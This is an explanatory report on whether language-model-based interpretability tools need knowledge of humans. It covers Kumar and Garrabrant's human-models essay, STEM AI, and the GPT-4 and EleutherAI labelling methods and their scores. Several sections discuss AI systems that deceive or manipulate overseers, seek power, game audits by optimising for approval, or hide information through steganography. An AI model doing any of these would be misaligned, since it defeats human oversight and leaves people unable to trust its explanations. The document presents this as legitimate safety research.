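# Automated interpretability systems built from language models that already model humans

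## What it would mean for an interpreter not to model humans

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations, and an automatic training process, not a programmer, sets the numbers (the weights) that govern them. Developers can therefore print out every weight and still not know why the network gave one answer rather than another. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, considers this a safety problem. He argues that training might give a model the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, and that developers who cannot look inside the model have little chance of catching it "red-handed".

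Researchers did the early interpretability work by hand. Large networks have too many parts for that, so most automated systems use a second AI, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Such a model has learned a great deal about people from an enormous amount of human writing. Whether the job requires that knowledge has some practical importance, because one family of AI safety proposals calls for powerful systems that know as little as possible about people. If those systems could not explain a language model, people or other AI systems would have to.

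### From activations to labels

The *subject model* is the neural network that someone wants explained, and the *interpreter* is the system that explains it. When the subject model processes an input, each of its internal components outputs a number, its *activation*. The smallest components are *neurons*. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each neuron has one activation per token.

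It would be convenient if every neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Many do not: the same neuron may respond to legal citations, Korean text and the names of rivers. Researchers therefore often look at combinations. The activations at one layer of the network form a list of numbers, a vector x, and a *feature* is a direction in the space of such vectors that researchers treat as a single unit of meaning. A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that learns to rewrite x as a combination of a few features from a large set. In its simplest form it computes

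f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where each entry of f gives the strength of one feature, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

as small as possible. The left-hand term grows when the reconstruction x̂ is poor, the sum grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, or to people. What comes out is a numbered list of directions, and the job of working out what number 20,417 is about remains.

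In an invented example, feature 20,417 has an activation of zero on nearly all text, 7.1 on "wish" in "I wish I had called her", 6.4 on "only" in "if only we had left earlier", and 0.3 on "wish" in "I wish you a happy birthday". Most people who saw those examples would write the *label* "expressions of regret". A label is a short description in ordinary language of what a neuron or feature responds to or causes. An interpreter with no idea what regret is might still report that the feature is active on "wish" when "had" follows within a few tokens, and that raising it makes certain later tokens more probable. Either description could predict the activations fairly well on these sentences, but only the label would help on a sentence like "I should never have sold the house", which expresses regret without the word "wish".

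A *circuit* is the set of components in a network that together carry out a particular task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. To identify a circuit, researchers trace which components feed into which others, then disable some to see whether the network fails at the task.

### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, sets out the reasons for keeping knowledge of people out of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. Much safety research tries to make an AGI learn what people want from their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant call what the system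 learns this way a human model, and they also apply the term to designs that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour. Here, *human model* means any knowledge inside an AI system that lets it predict or imitate what people think, want, say or approve of. A language model qualifies almost by definition, because its basic training task is to predict what somebody wrote next.

Kumar and Garrabrant's leading argument concerns audits. Suppose an AGI has designed a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers test it on invented city data. The designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. If the AGI models transport but not people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AGI could not have optimized for human approval. If it also models human approval, its designs may be better suited to winning approval than to serving the city, and the engineers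 would have trouble noticing because they rely on human judgement themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a human model makes the audit less independent by raising the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process, meaning how much one tells you about the other. They compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the material.

They concede that a system without human models still has the problem. Engineers who discard designs that look bad and rebuild also slowly select for designs that fool them. But this selection happens only between versions of the system, whereas a human model lets it happen continuously inside the system.

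People usually judge the explanations an interpreter produces by whether they look right, so the audit argument applies rather directly to interpretability. It perhaps applies more directly there than to transit design, because a transit design is eventually tested by whether the trains run.

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is about bugs. A first AGI may differ from the intended design through some mundane mistake, so they want all the nearby designs to be safe too. Mistakes seem worse when the system's knowledge concerns what people value. If an error flipped the sign of the objective, they would much rather the objective were about solving puzzles than about human preferences. They include manipulation in this argument because a good psychological model of overseers makes it far easier to hide activity from them or persuade them. In their view, a system that models people accurately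 is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them. An insecure system that accurately encodes what people care about also gives hostile parties something to threaten. More speculatively, they worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself have morally relevant experiences, and that a system that models agents might develop agent-like parts, though they think the added risk from the latter is small.

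None of this is meant to be decisive, and the essay acknowledges reasons why so few people work on systems without human models. It is unclear how to put such systems to good use, or how to turn someone's vague wish into a precise task without modelling that person. Modelling people may also be the best route to high performance.

The most important difficulty for interpretability is what "Thoughts on Human Models" calls implicit human models. Even an abstract task carries some information about the people who set it. A transit system is for passengers, and a puzzle reflects its designer's habits. A language model carries far more of this information. It is a compressed record of human writing, and its internal structure exists because that structure helped to predict people. An interpreter that started out knowing nothing about humans and came to understand such a network would, to that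 extent, have acquired a human model. For this task, keeping people out of the training data may only delay the point at which the interpreter models humans.

### An AI that knows only science

STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) is the proposal that takes Kumar and Garrabrant's advice most literally. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it as a model trained purely on abstract problems from those fields, while its developers use transparency tools (interpretability methods, as called above) to make sure that it is not modeling anything outside its sandbox. A system that has never learned how people behave should be much worse at deceiving them.

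Hubinger, then also at MIRI, thinks that even with restricted training data, the best STEM AIs, if pushed to the limit, would probably develop goals that put them at odds with humans, since goals such as acquiring resources serve almost any purpose. The sandbox condition is not quite enough either, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still build a second model that considers other things. He suggests either preventing the system from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal or ensuring that any such search is short-sighted, and he hopes that the absence of human models would make either condition easier to enforce. The benefits could still be large, for instance in protein folding or nanotechnology.

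He argues that STEM AI, unlike every other proposal on his list, could not contribute to alignment research. Its safety guarantees come from its "not modeling or thinking about humans in any way", which rules out thinking about how to align AIs with them. He worries that it would therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI, without a matching gain in safety. He mentions applications that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, but is unsure that they would.

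Hubinger's point is mainly that doing alignment research would void the guarantee, and less that the system would be bad at it.

The proposal also depends, awkwardly, on someone to run the transparency tools that check the sandbox. Those tools must be able to recognise thought about humans when it occurs, and the obvious candidate to run them is a person, or an AI that knows people well. Hubinger seems to have had this checking problem in mind in 2021, when he commented on a study of how language models store facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* reported that erasing typically 5 to 30 neurons removed roughly 40 to 60 per cent of a model's knowledge of a relation such as "place of birth". He suggested that if the method scaled, it might eventually be used to ensure that an AI was not modelling humans. But knowing where people were born is very different from modelling their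 psychology, and a deletion that leaves about half the knowledge in place would not convince many auditors that the rest of the AI's knowledge of humans was gone.

### Could interpretability be the exception?

Interpretability looks as if it might escape Hubinger's verdict, because its raw evidence, weights and activations, is numerical. Tracing influence between components is a problem about a very large graph, and an interpreter can check a proposed circuit by switching parts off and measuring what changes. An AI trained on mathematics and engineering could treat a language model as a mechanism to take apart, without considering the people behind the text.

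An interpreter seems able to do part of its work without modeling humans. The autoencoder's formula shows that finding a sparse set of directions requires no knowledge of people, and neither does measuring the effect of removing one. The difficulty is in saying what a direction is for. The labels "active on 'wish' before 'had'" and "regret" may both fit the measurements, but a safety researcher has to rely on the label to predict how the model will treat a sentence nobody has tried.

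An interpreter that does not model humans would also have difficulty choosing what to look at. A large model may have millions of features, and the ones that worry Amodei involve deceit and the pursuit of power. An interpreter without a concept of deceit might accurately describe each component of a deceitful computation without flagging it as important. A human researcher could point to the behaviour and ask for its mechanism. That would work for known behaviours but would not help much with those nobody has thought to ask about.

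Even if a STEM-only system could interpret a language model, it might learn about people by doing so. If the system was restricted to STEM to prevent that, giving it a language model to study would work against the restriction, because the model contains a great deal of information about people in numerical form.

### Garrabrant and Shah on where to draw the line

Garrabrant discussed these questions with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation published in August 2021. Shah had already objected to the 2019 essay. He argued that picking out the behaviour people want from the vast space of possible behaviours takes many bits of information, and that a system that has those bits and interprets them correctly already understands humans very well. A system without them, he argued, is less useful.

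In the conversation he proposed to treat human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. He said a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, since physics requires little knowledge of people and marketing requires a lot, whatever the source of the training feedback. Garrabrant answered that human oversight can lead a system to model people even when the task does not. Their example was iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme in which people answer questions with the help of a model and the next model learns to imitate the result. Because the humans in that scheme also supervise, the system learns their habits of judgement as well as the physics.

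Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated the point before the discussion. In his restatement, feedback on results can contain almost no information about humans, but feedback on the process that produced them must contain more, because there seems to be no tidy, human-independent theory of good reasoning to base it on. He guessed that process feedback might increase the information about humans tenfold for a physics system, though he admitted making up the number, and by perhaps one per cent for a sales or marketing system.

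Developers can reward an interpreter for results, such as predicting activations correctly or naming the components whose removal breaks a behaviour. They can also reward it for explanations that a reviewer finds convincing, or for investigating in a way that a reviewer finds sensible, but this feedback teaches the interpreter about reviewers.

Garrabrant's own reasons had changed since 2019. He now cared most about which kinds of thinking an overseer can tell apart. He thought researchers might, with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, learn to distinguish a superhuman system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people to manipulate them from one that models people for a legitimate purpose. The defensible line therefore permits thinking about physics and excludes everything to do with humans, since a line that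 also permitted some modelling of humans would be very hard to draw.

A rule against modeling humans is hard for interpreters of language models to follow. To explain a feature that drives flattery, an interpreter has to represent flattery. An overseer who monitored the interpreter's internals would routinely see representations of human weakness that it needs for its work, and so could not treat their presence as a warning sign.

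An interpreter might work from definitions of deception in game theory that mention senders, receivers and beliefs rather than humans, but this may not help either. When an audience member asked a similar question about agents in general, Garrabrant replied that reasoning about them was "already scary, but not as scary" as modelling people. Shah agreed that anyone who takes this path should probably put general reasoning about agents outside the barrier as well. On that view, an interpreter that looks for deception in purely mathematical terms would also be outside the barrier.

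Shah agreed with the direction of Garrabrant's argument but disagreed about what to do. He granted that a STEM-only system somewhat smarter than people would be lower-risk, and cited AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, as evidence that some scientific work needs no human models. But he argued that a much more capable STEM-only system with goals of its own would have reason to acquire resources, would quickly learn about humans while doing so, and would have no intention of helping them. He also thought it unlikely that a system could be trained to reason well about science in general without learning how from people. He preferred to improve the oversight of systems that do model humans, which he judged more than a hundred times more likely to work. Garrabrant did not expect the STEM route to succeed either, but he wanted to keep it open because its risks differ in kind from those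 of the main route and he was satisfied with neither.

Towards the end of their discussion, Shah and Garrabrant suspected that much of their disagreement came from how optimistic each was about transparency in a broad sense. For Shah, this included inspecting a network's learned concepts to see whether "a deception neuron" is firing. So Shah's plan needs interpretability to work well on models that contain a lot of knowledge about humans, while Garrabrant's needs it to certify that this knowledge is absent.

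### Two claims and four kinds of knowledge

Any interpreter that contains an ordinary language model plainly models humans, but this does not settle whether an interpreter without a model of humans could do the same work. Researchers use language models because they are available, write fluent English and follow instructions, and a choice made for convenience is weak evidence about what the task requires. Better evidence comes from interpreters that lack the human knowledge, either because they are not language models or because developers filtered their training data or removed the knowledge after training.

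Such cases are hard to interpret when "human knowledge" is treated as a single category. This report divides it into four kinds below, a division that Kumar and Garrabrant do not make.

*Concept knowledge* means knowing what human texts are about, such as regret, sarcasm or a court of appeal. Labeling feature 20,417 required it. *Psychological knowledge* means knowing how agents form motives, conceal them and deceive. An interpreter would use it to distinguish a feature for regret from one for feigned regret, which a model might express to get a customer to drop a complaint. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, since anyone who understands courts of appeal also understands that people who lose a case want the verdict overturned.

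*Research knowledge* means having read published interpretability findings. If a language model names a well-known circuit in a well-known network, it may have recalled it from a paper. This has little to do with the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe, but it can spoil an experiment by making an interpreter look better at discovery than it is.

A *reader model* is a representation of the person or model that will read or judge the explanation. Some adjustment to the reader seems unavoidable. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* doubts that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a human to grasp. Anyone who tries must leave things out, and what to leave out depends on the reader. Reader models range from a fixed word limit to a detailed prediction of what will persuade a particular auditor, and the audit argument applies to the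 detailed kind. Its warning about manipulation mainly concerns psychological knowledge. Concept knowledge, which labelling seems to need most, appears the least alarming of the four kinds, though Garrabrant's strict line would exclude it too.

For every case, we can ask whether the interpreter models humans and whether the subject model is about humans. Here, a subject model is about humans if its training data record what people say or do. These two properties can vary independently.

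| | Subject model about humans | Subject model not about humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpreter knows humans** | A language model labels the features of another language model | A language model explains a network that predicts protein structures |
| **Interpreter does not know humans** | A search algorithm traces a circuit in a language model | A search algorithm traces a circuit in a network that adds numbers |

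Only the lower left cell directly tests whether a STEM-only system could interpret language models. Success in the lower right is easier and proves less, because a network that adds numbers contains nothing about people for the interpreter to miss. Both answers are matters of degree, as Shah's scale would suggest. A chess network trained on grandmasters' games has learned something about how people play, while one trained only by playing against itself has not, though the two may look much alike from the outside.

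## GPT-4 explaining the neurons of GPT-2

Much of today's automated interpretability follows a method that OpenAI published in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which proposes other ways to score labels, still described the method as among the most successful approaches.

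GPT-4's labels alone cannot show how well an interpreter without knowledge of people would have labeled the neurons. But some steps of the method do not use a language model, and Bills and colleagues also compared GPT-4's labels with tables of tokens, which contain no information about people beyond the counts.

### From excerpts to a label

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers, and each layer's block of neurons processes one token position at a time. The method first collects evidence about each neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which later reran the procedure with different prompts, reports that this step runs 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2, records every neuron's activation on every token, and keeps the five excerpts that contain each neuron's highest activations. (Other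 accounts give slightly different numbers.) The sorting depends on people only because they wrote the excerpts, and it would work just as well on a network trained on chess moves.

GPT-4 then receives the chosen excerpts as a list, with one token and its activation per line, along with a few worked examples, and writes a short explanation. Explanations from the project include "days of the week", "color-related words" and "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities". This step depends on GPT-4's knowledge of concepts, because a list with high activations beside "Wednesday" and "Friday" does not contain the idea of a week.

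The other kinds of human knowledge seem to matter much less. None of these labels requires an understanding of motives or deception, and GPT-4 probably could not have recalled them from published research, since hardly anyone had labelled these neurons before. Newer models might be able to, because OpenAI released all its labels and these may be in their training data.

### Scoring the label by simulation

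A label that sounds right may still be wrong, so Bills and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, read the label and some further excerpts without their activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations sᵢ and the real ones aᵢ:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and a score near 0 means that they have no linear relation to them.

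Suppose, as an invented example, that a neuron responds to regret and that each word of "He sadly regretted the mistake" is one token.

| | He | sadly | regretted | the | mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | |
| Simulated from "expressions of regret" | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Simulated from "the word 'regretted'" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
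| Average activation of each token elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.94 |

For the first label, the numerator is 37 and the sums under the root are 48 and 30, so r = 37/√1440, or about 0.98. The second label misses two of the three words that activate the neuron, but it still scores 40/√(48 × 51.2), or about 0.81, because the largest activation dominates the calculation. OpenAI treats 0.8 as the threshold for a label that accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so the second label would pass even though it leaves out regret. Squaring the scores shows the difference better. The first label accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation and the second for about 65 per cent.

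The baseline in the last row uses no label. It predicts each activation from the neuron's average on the same token in other texts, and its score is close to the concept label's. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the interpreter needed a concept of regret.

Simulation probably draws on concept knowledge even more than labelling does, since the simulator has to infer from the word "regret" alone that the neuron should activate somewhat on "mistake". Because the explainer and simulator are the same model, a label could in principle carry information that GPT-4 picks up and a person does not, a risk that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) call steganography in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. Bills and colleagues found that people also preferred the labels that scored well. The explainer is told nothing about its audience beyond the request for a short answer,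 so any model of the reader it uses is limited.

Correlation leaves open whether the neuron has any influence on what GPT-2 does. For that, Bills and colleagues devised *ablation scoring*, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how far GPT-2's predictions change:

1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))]

m(x) is GPT-2's next-token probabilities throughout a text x, s(x) is the simulated activations of neuron n, and μ is that neuron's average activation. E is the average over texts. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. The score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the simulated activations do no better than the constant average. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly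 used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

The choice of excerpts also affects the score. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample contains little to predict, and Bills and colleagues also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. A label can score well on such a mixture just by identifying the kind of text that activates the neuron. *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes a case from later work on features found by sparse coding, in which GPT-4's explanations were enough to tell strongly activating fragments from random ones but did not explain the variation within a fragment.

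### How the labels scored

Most of the labels were poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting". A later count of the released data found closer to 1,700, still only about 0.6 per cent. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10.

Lee and colleagues scored new labels for randomly chosen neurons, using a cheaper model as simulator, and got similar figures of about 0.12 when GPT-4 wrote the labels and 0.10 when GPT-3.5 did. For neurons that had originally scored above 0.35, the new averages were only 0.23 to 0.24. The weaker simulator must explain some of that drop. Luck probably explains some too, since selecting neurons for high scores also selects those that happened to score well the first time.

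Scores are lower in the later layers of GPT-2 and drop steeply for larger subject models. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons lie mostly in the early layers, where the network has done little to combine a word with its context. One would expect the token's identity to matter most in those layers and an understanding of the passage to matter least.

OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, and found that GPT-4's were worse. Both GPT-4 and the contractors had a great deal of knowledge about people, so the comparison cannot show whether that knowledge was necessary for explaining the neurons.

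The explainer's size is more informative, because larger models generally know more. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the gain as slow. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that at least part of the gain doesn't come from knowledge. They replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain excerpt followed by the words that activated the neuron most. This simpler prompt closed the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose labels for random neurons scored 0.125 and 0.124 on average. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The simpler prompt raised GPT-3.5's average rating from 3.5 to 4.3, while GPT-4's stayed at about 4.4.

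So GPT-3.5 had mostly struggled with the format. It may already have had every concept needed to explain these neurons. Or GPT-4 may have written subtler labels that the simulator, itself a version of GPT-3.5, could not use.

OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 revise its labels. GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples to its first label, the researchers run them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 rewrites the label based on the activations. For a neuron labelled "regret", useful counterexamples might be sentences about relief, apology or grief. Choosing them takes knowledge of concepts, and arguably some knowledge of psychology, since someone who apologises may not be sorry, but measuring GPT-2's response to them takes neither. *NeuronScope* (2026) extends the idea to neurons with several meanings. It sorts a neuron's activations into groups and uses feedback from the network to refine an explanation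 for each group.

Changing the subject model also raised scores. Networks trained with different activation functions (the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output) were easier to explain, though the interpreter's knowledge of people was unchanged.

### Tables of tokens as a baseline

The project's baselines provide its most direct evidence on whether the interpreter needs human knowledge. A *token lookup table* stores the neuron's average activation on each token and predicts that average whenever the token appears, as in the last row of the example. A program can build one using only counting and division. Bills and colleagues also had GPT-4 explain the table's top entries, which makes it possible to distinguish what GPT-4 gets from individual tokens and what it gets from whole passages.

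Another kind of table requires no text at all. The notes to OpenAI's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, define the input weight of token t for neuron n as

e_t · diag(g) · w_n

where e_t is the list of numbers with which GPT-2 represents the token, g is a set of scaling factors that the network applies before the neuron, and w_n is the neuron's incoming weights. The result estimates how strongly the token by itself pushes the neuron up or down. A similar product with the outgoing weights estimates which next tokens the neuron makes more likely.

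Either table gives a token the same value wherever it appears, so a label can outperform it only if the neuron's activation depends on context. OpenAI found some such neurons and published a list of clusters that explanations describe well and tokens do not. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, found neurons for similes by looking for cases where the token baselines fell short. A table cannot separate "like" in "she ran like the wind" from "like" in "I like tea". These neurons were hand-picked, so we cannot infer from them the share of the 307,200 neurons for which a label adds anything.

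Only some of the neurons that depend on context also depend on human concepts. Similes are a human device, and explaining one takes some grasp of what the writer is comparing. But the researchers also found a "pattern break" neuron, which they class as sensitive to context, and a break in a pattern is easy to define without mentioning people. A system trained only on mathematics could plausibly have described it. Conversely, the days of the week are a human convention, but a table with seven entries (and some abbreviations) captures them without any idea of what a week is. Such a table can't describe a neuron that depends on context.

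As with the regret feature, a label can still help with words that were not in the evidence. If GPT-4's knowledge of concepts is useful, the benefit should appear on those words.

### Testing what the labels predict

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested this on the labels most likely to pass. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label should cover and put each into a sentence. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. They then checked the material by hand, found more than 95 per cent of the sentences valid, and removed the rest.

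The labels did not generalise well. Neurons were active on 64 per cent of the examples that their labels covered (precision), and the labels covered 50 per cent of the examples on which the neurons were active (recall). The harmonic mean of the two, F1, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contain real information. But a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, and it was active in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

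The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response. If a neuron responds strongly to colours and faintly to many other things, recall is low even when the label describes the neuron's main behaviour. This strictness does not explain the precision errors, which are cases where the label predicted a response and the neuron did not activate at all.

These mistakes seem to come from too much concept knowledge, or at least from too much reliance on it. A person who sees violet and pink will assume that magenta belongs with them, and GPT-4 also grouped them together, but GPT-2 need not group concepts this way. Leo Gao, another OpenAI researcher, had already noticed during the original project that explanations tended to be too broad.

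Simulation scores do little to catch such errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. If a proportion p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the scoring would miss the error about 199 times in 200. Among the 300 labels, higher scores from GPT-4 also did not go with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would make a relationship hard to detect.

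Huang and colleagues' other test was causal. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make GPT-2 answer 2001 again. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together account for 27 per cent of the labels, and swapped the activations of groups of neurons. They chose one group by taking the neurons that GPT-4's labels linked most confidently to the concept, one at random, and one by simple correlation, picking neurons that were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others.

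Neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. For numbers, the labels did better than chance but much worse than the correlation method. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron altered GPT-2's behaviour in the expected way, which suggests that the problem is partly with using single neurons as the unit of analysis, not just with the labels.

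The correlation method found the relevant neurons better than GPT-4's labels did, even though it used a program with no understanding of people. But it had two advantages. It used activations on the test inputs themselves, and it started from human concepts, because somebody first had to specify which tokens were numbers, verbs or places. The program needed no language model after that, but it could not have grouped the tokens without the list.

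Huang and colleagues also doubt that English is a good medium for explanations. It is unclear whether "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and more than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". People can ask each other what they meant, but a reader can't do that with a finished label. Later users have tried to improve the wording. Since May 2025, Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, has instructed the model to be more concise and leave out phrases like "related to" in its version of the method, *np_token-act-pair-logits*. Huang and colleagues suggest the more drastic remedy of writing explanations in a programming language, so that a computer could run them and nobody would have to guess what they mean. Describing neurons as graphs is a step in the same direction.

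### Concepts that have no human name

OpenAI conceded that its method may be unable to describe some neurons, because a neuron might represent many concepts at once, or a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". GPT-4's training gives it no special help with concepts that humans lack. If GPT-2 used a statistical regularity that no writer had ever noticed, GPT-4 could only describe it in a roundabout way or pick the nearest human idea, as it seems to have done with the colours.

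A neuron may score low because humans have no name for what it represents, because it has several unrelated meanings, or because GPT-4 missed an ordinary one. The score alone does not distinguish between these causes. OpenAI says it found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand, so the third is a real possibility. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the method counts a neuron as explained only if a short English label predicts its activations. The well-explained neurons therefore had to be ones that fit human vocabulary, and they do not show how much of GPT-2 fits it.

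Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that would be easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction and had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations from that label. They then held the simulated values fixed, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with them, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The adjustment is ordinary calculus, but its target is the activations GPT-4 predicts from an English phrase, so human concepts influence which parts of the network the researchers study as well as how they label them.

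In this method, even a correct label describes only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which would get the same label whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or counts sentences. OpenAI added that the techniques were still far from being able to reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

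## Labelling millions of features with language models

GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons were often poor, partly because many neurons have no single meaning. Researchers have since turned mostly to the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared labels for features with labels for neurons, using a test (described below) on which random labels score about 0.5. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.74 for feature labels and 0.59 for neuron labels. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.83 and 0.53.

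The same language model wrote and evaluated the labels in every case, so its model of people was the same for features as for neurons. The improvement came from the autoencoder, which is trained only on activations.

### From activating examples to a label

An autoencoder for one layer may have more than 100,000 features, so labelling them has to be cheap. Paulo and colleagues ran the subject model on 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15 per cent never activated on this text, and 30 per cent activated no more than 200 times, which leaves little evidence for labelling them.

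For each feature with enough evidence, Llama 3.1 70B received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets marked the active tokens, and a list after each excerpt gave their activation strengths. The model then wrote one short description. The researchers estimated the cost at $200 per million features. Asking the model to reason step by step took much longer and hardly changed the scores.

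An explainer that sees only the excerpts that activate a feature most tends to write a narrow label, while one that sees excerpts from the whole range of activations tends to write a broad one. On average the broad labels scored slightly better (a median of 0.74 against 0.72), but the differences for individual features were far larger. One feature's strongest excerpts led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields, and that label scored 0.74. Excerpts from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and they led to a label that scored 0.93. The feature seems to respond largely to a string of letters, so knowing what a buffer is misled the explainer. Knowing what leftovers are helped it with another feature, for which the strongest excerpts produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while excerpts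 from the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

### Scoring a label without simulating the feature

Simulation requires predicting an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues consider most of that effort wasted on autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all tokens. They think a label should mainly help someone distinguish text that activates the feature from text that does not. Their *detection* score tests this. A language model, the *judge*, reads the label and a mix of excerpts, half of which activate the feature, and answers yes or no to whether each excerpt activates it. The score is the share of correct answers.

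Here is an invented example with the regret feature and two possible labels.

| Excerpt | Feature active? | Judge's answer for "expressions of regret" | Judge's answer for "the word 'wish'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I wish I had called her | yes | yes | yes |
| If only we had left earlier | yes | yes | no |
| I should never have sold the house | yes | yes | no |
| Make a wish and blow out the candles | no | no | yes |
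| He apologised for the delay | no | yes | no |
| The train leaves at nine | no | no | no |

The concept label gets five answers out of six right, for a score of 0.83, and the word label gets three, for a score of 0.50. But the candles sentence is an unusually hard test, because inactive excerpts are normally chosen at random and few would contain "wish". With a typical random sentence in its place, the word label would score 0.67. Paulo and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest taking inactive excerpts from similar features instead.

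Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also makes it look more accurate than it would on ordinary text. Most features are active in less than 0.1 per cent of text. For such a feature, a judge that was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of excerpt would flag more than 50 inactive excerpts as active for every active one it found in ordinary text.

*Fuzzing* is a similar test for individual tokens. The judge sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the label. For the regret feature, a mark on "wish" in "I wish I had called her" would be correct and a mark on "her" would not. A label can pass one test and fail the other. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because such verbs also appear in many sentences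 that do not activate the feature.

Two further scores avoid asking the judge for an answer. *Embedding* scoring uses a small encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, and checks whether the label's vector lies closer to those of active excerpts than to those of inactive ones. *Surprisal* scoring measures how much the label helps a language model predict an excerpt x:

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

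where z is the label and z₀ is the filler description "Various unrelated sentences". A good label should raise this difference more for active excerpts than for inactive ones.

To see which scores people would agree with, the researchers had human raters judge how well 81 labels described a total of 700 excerpts.

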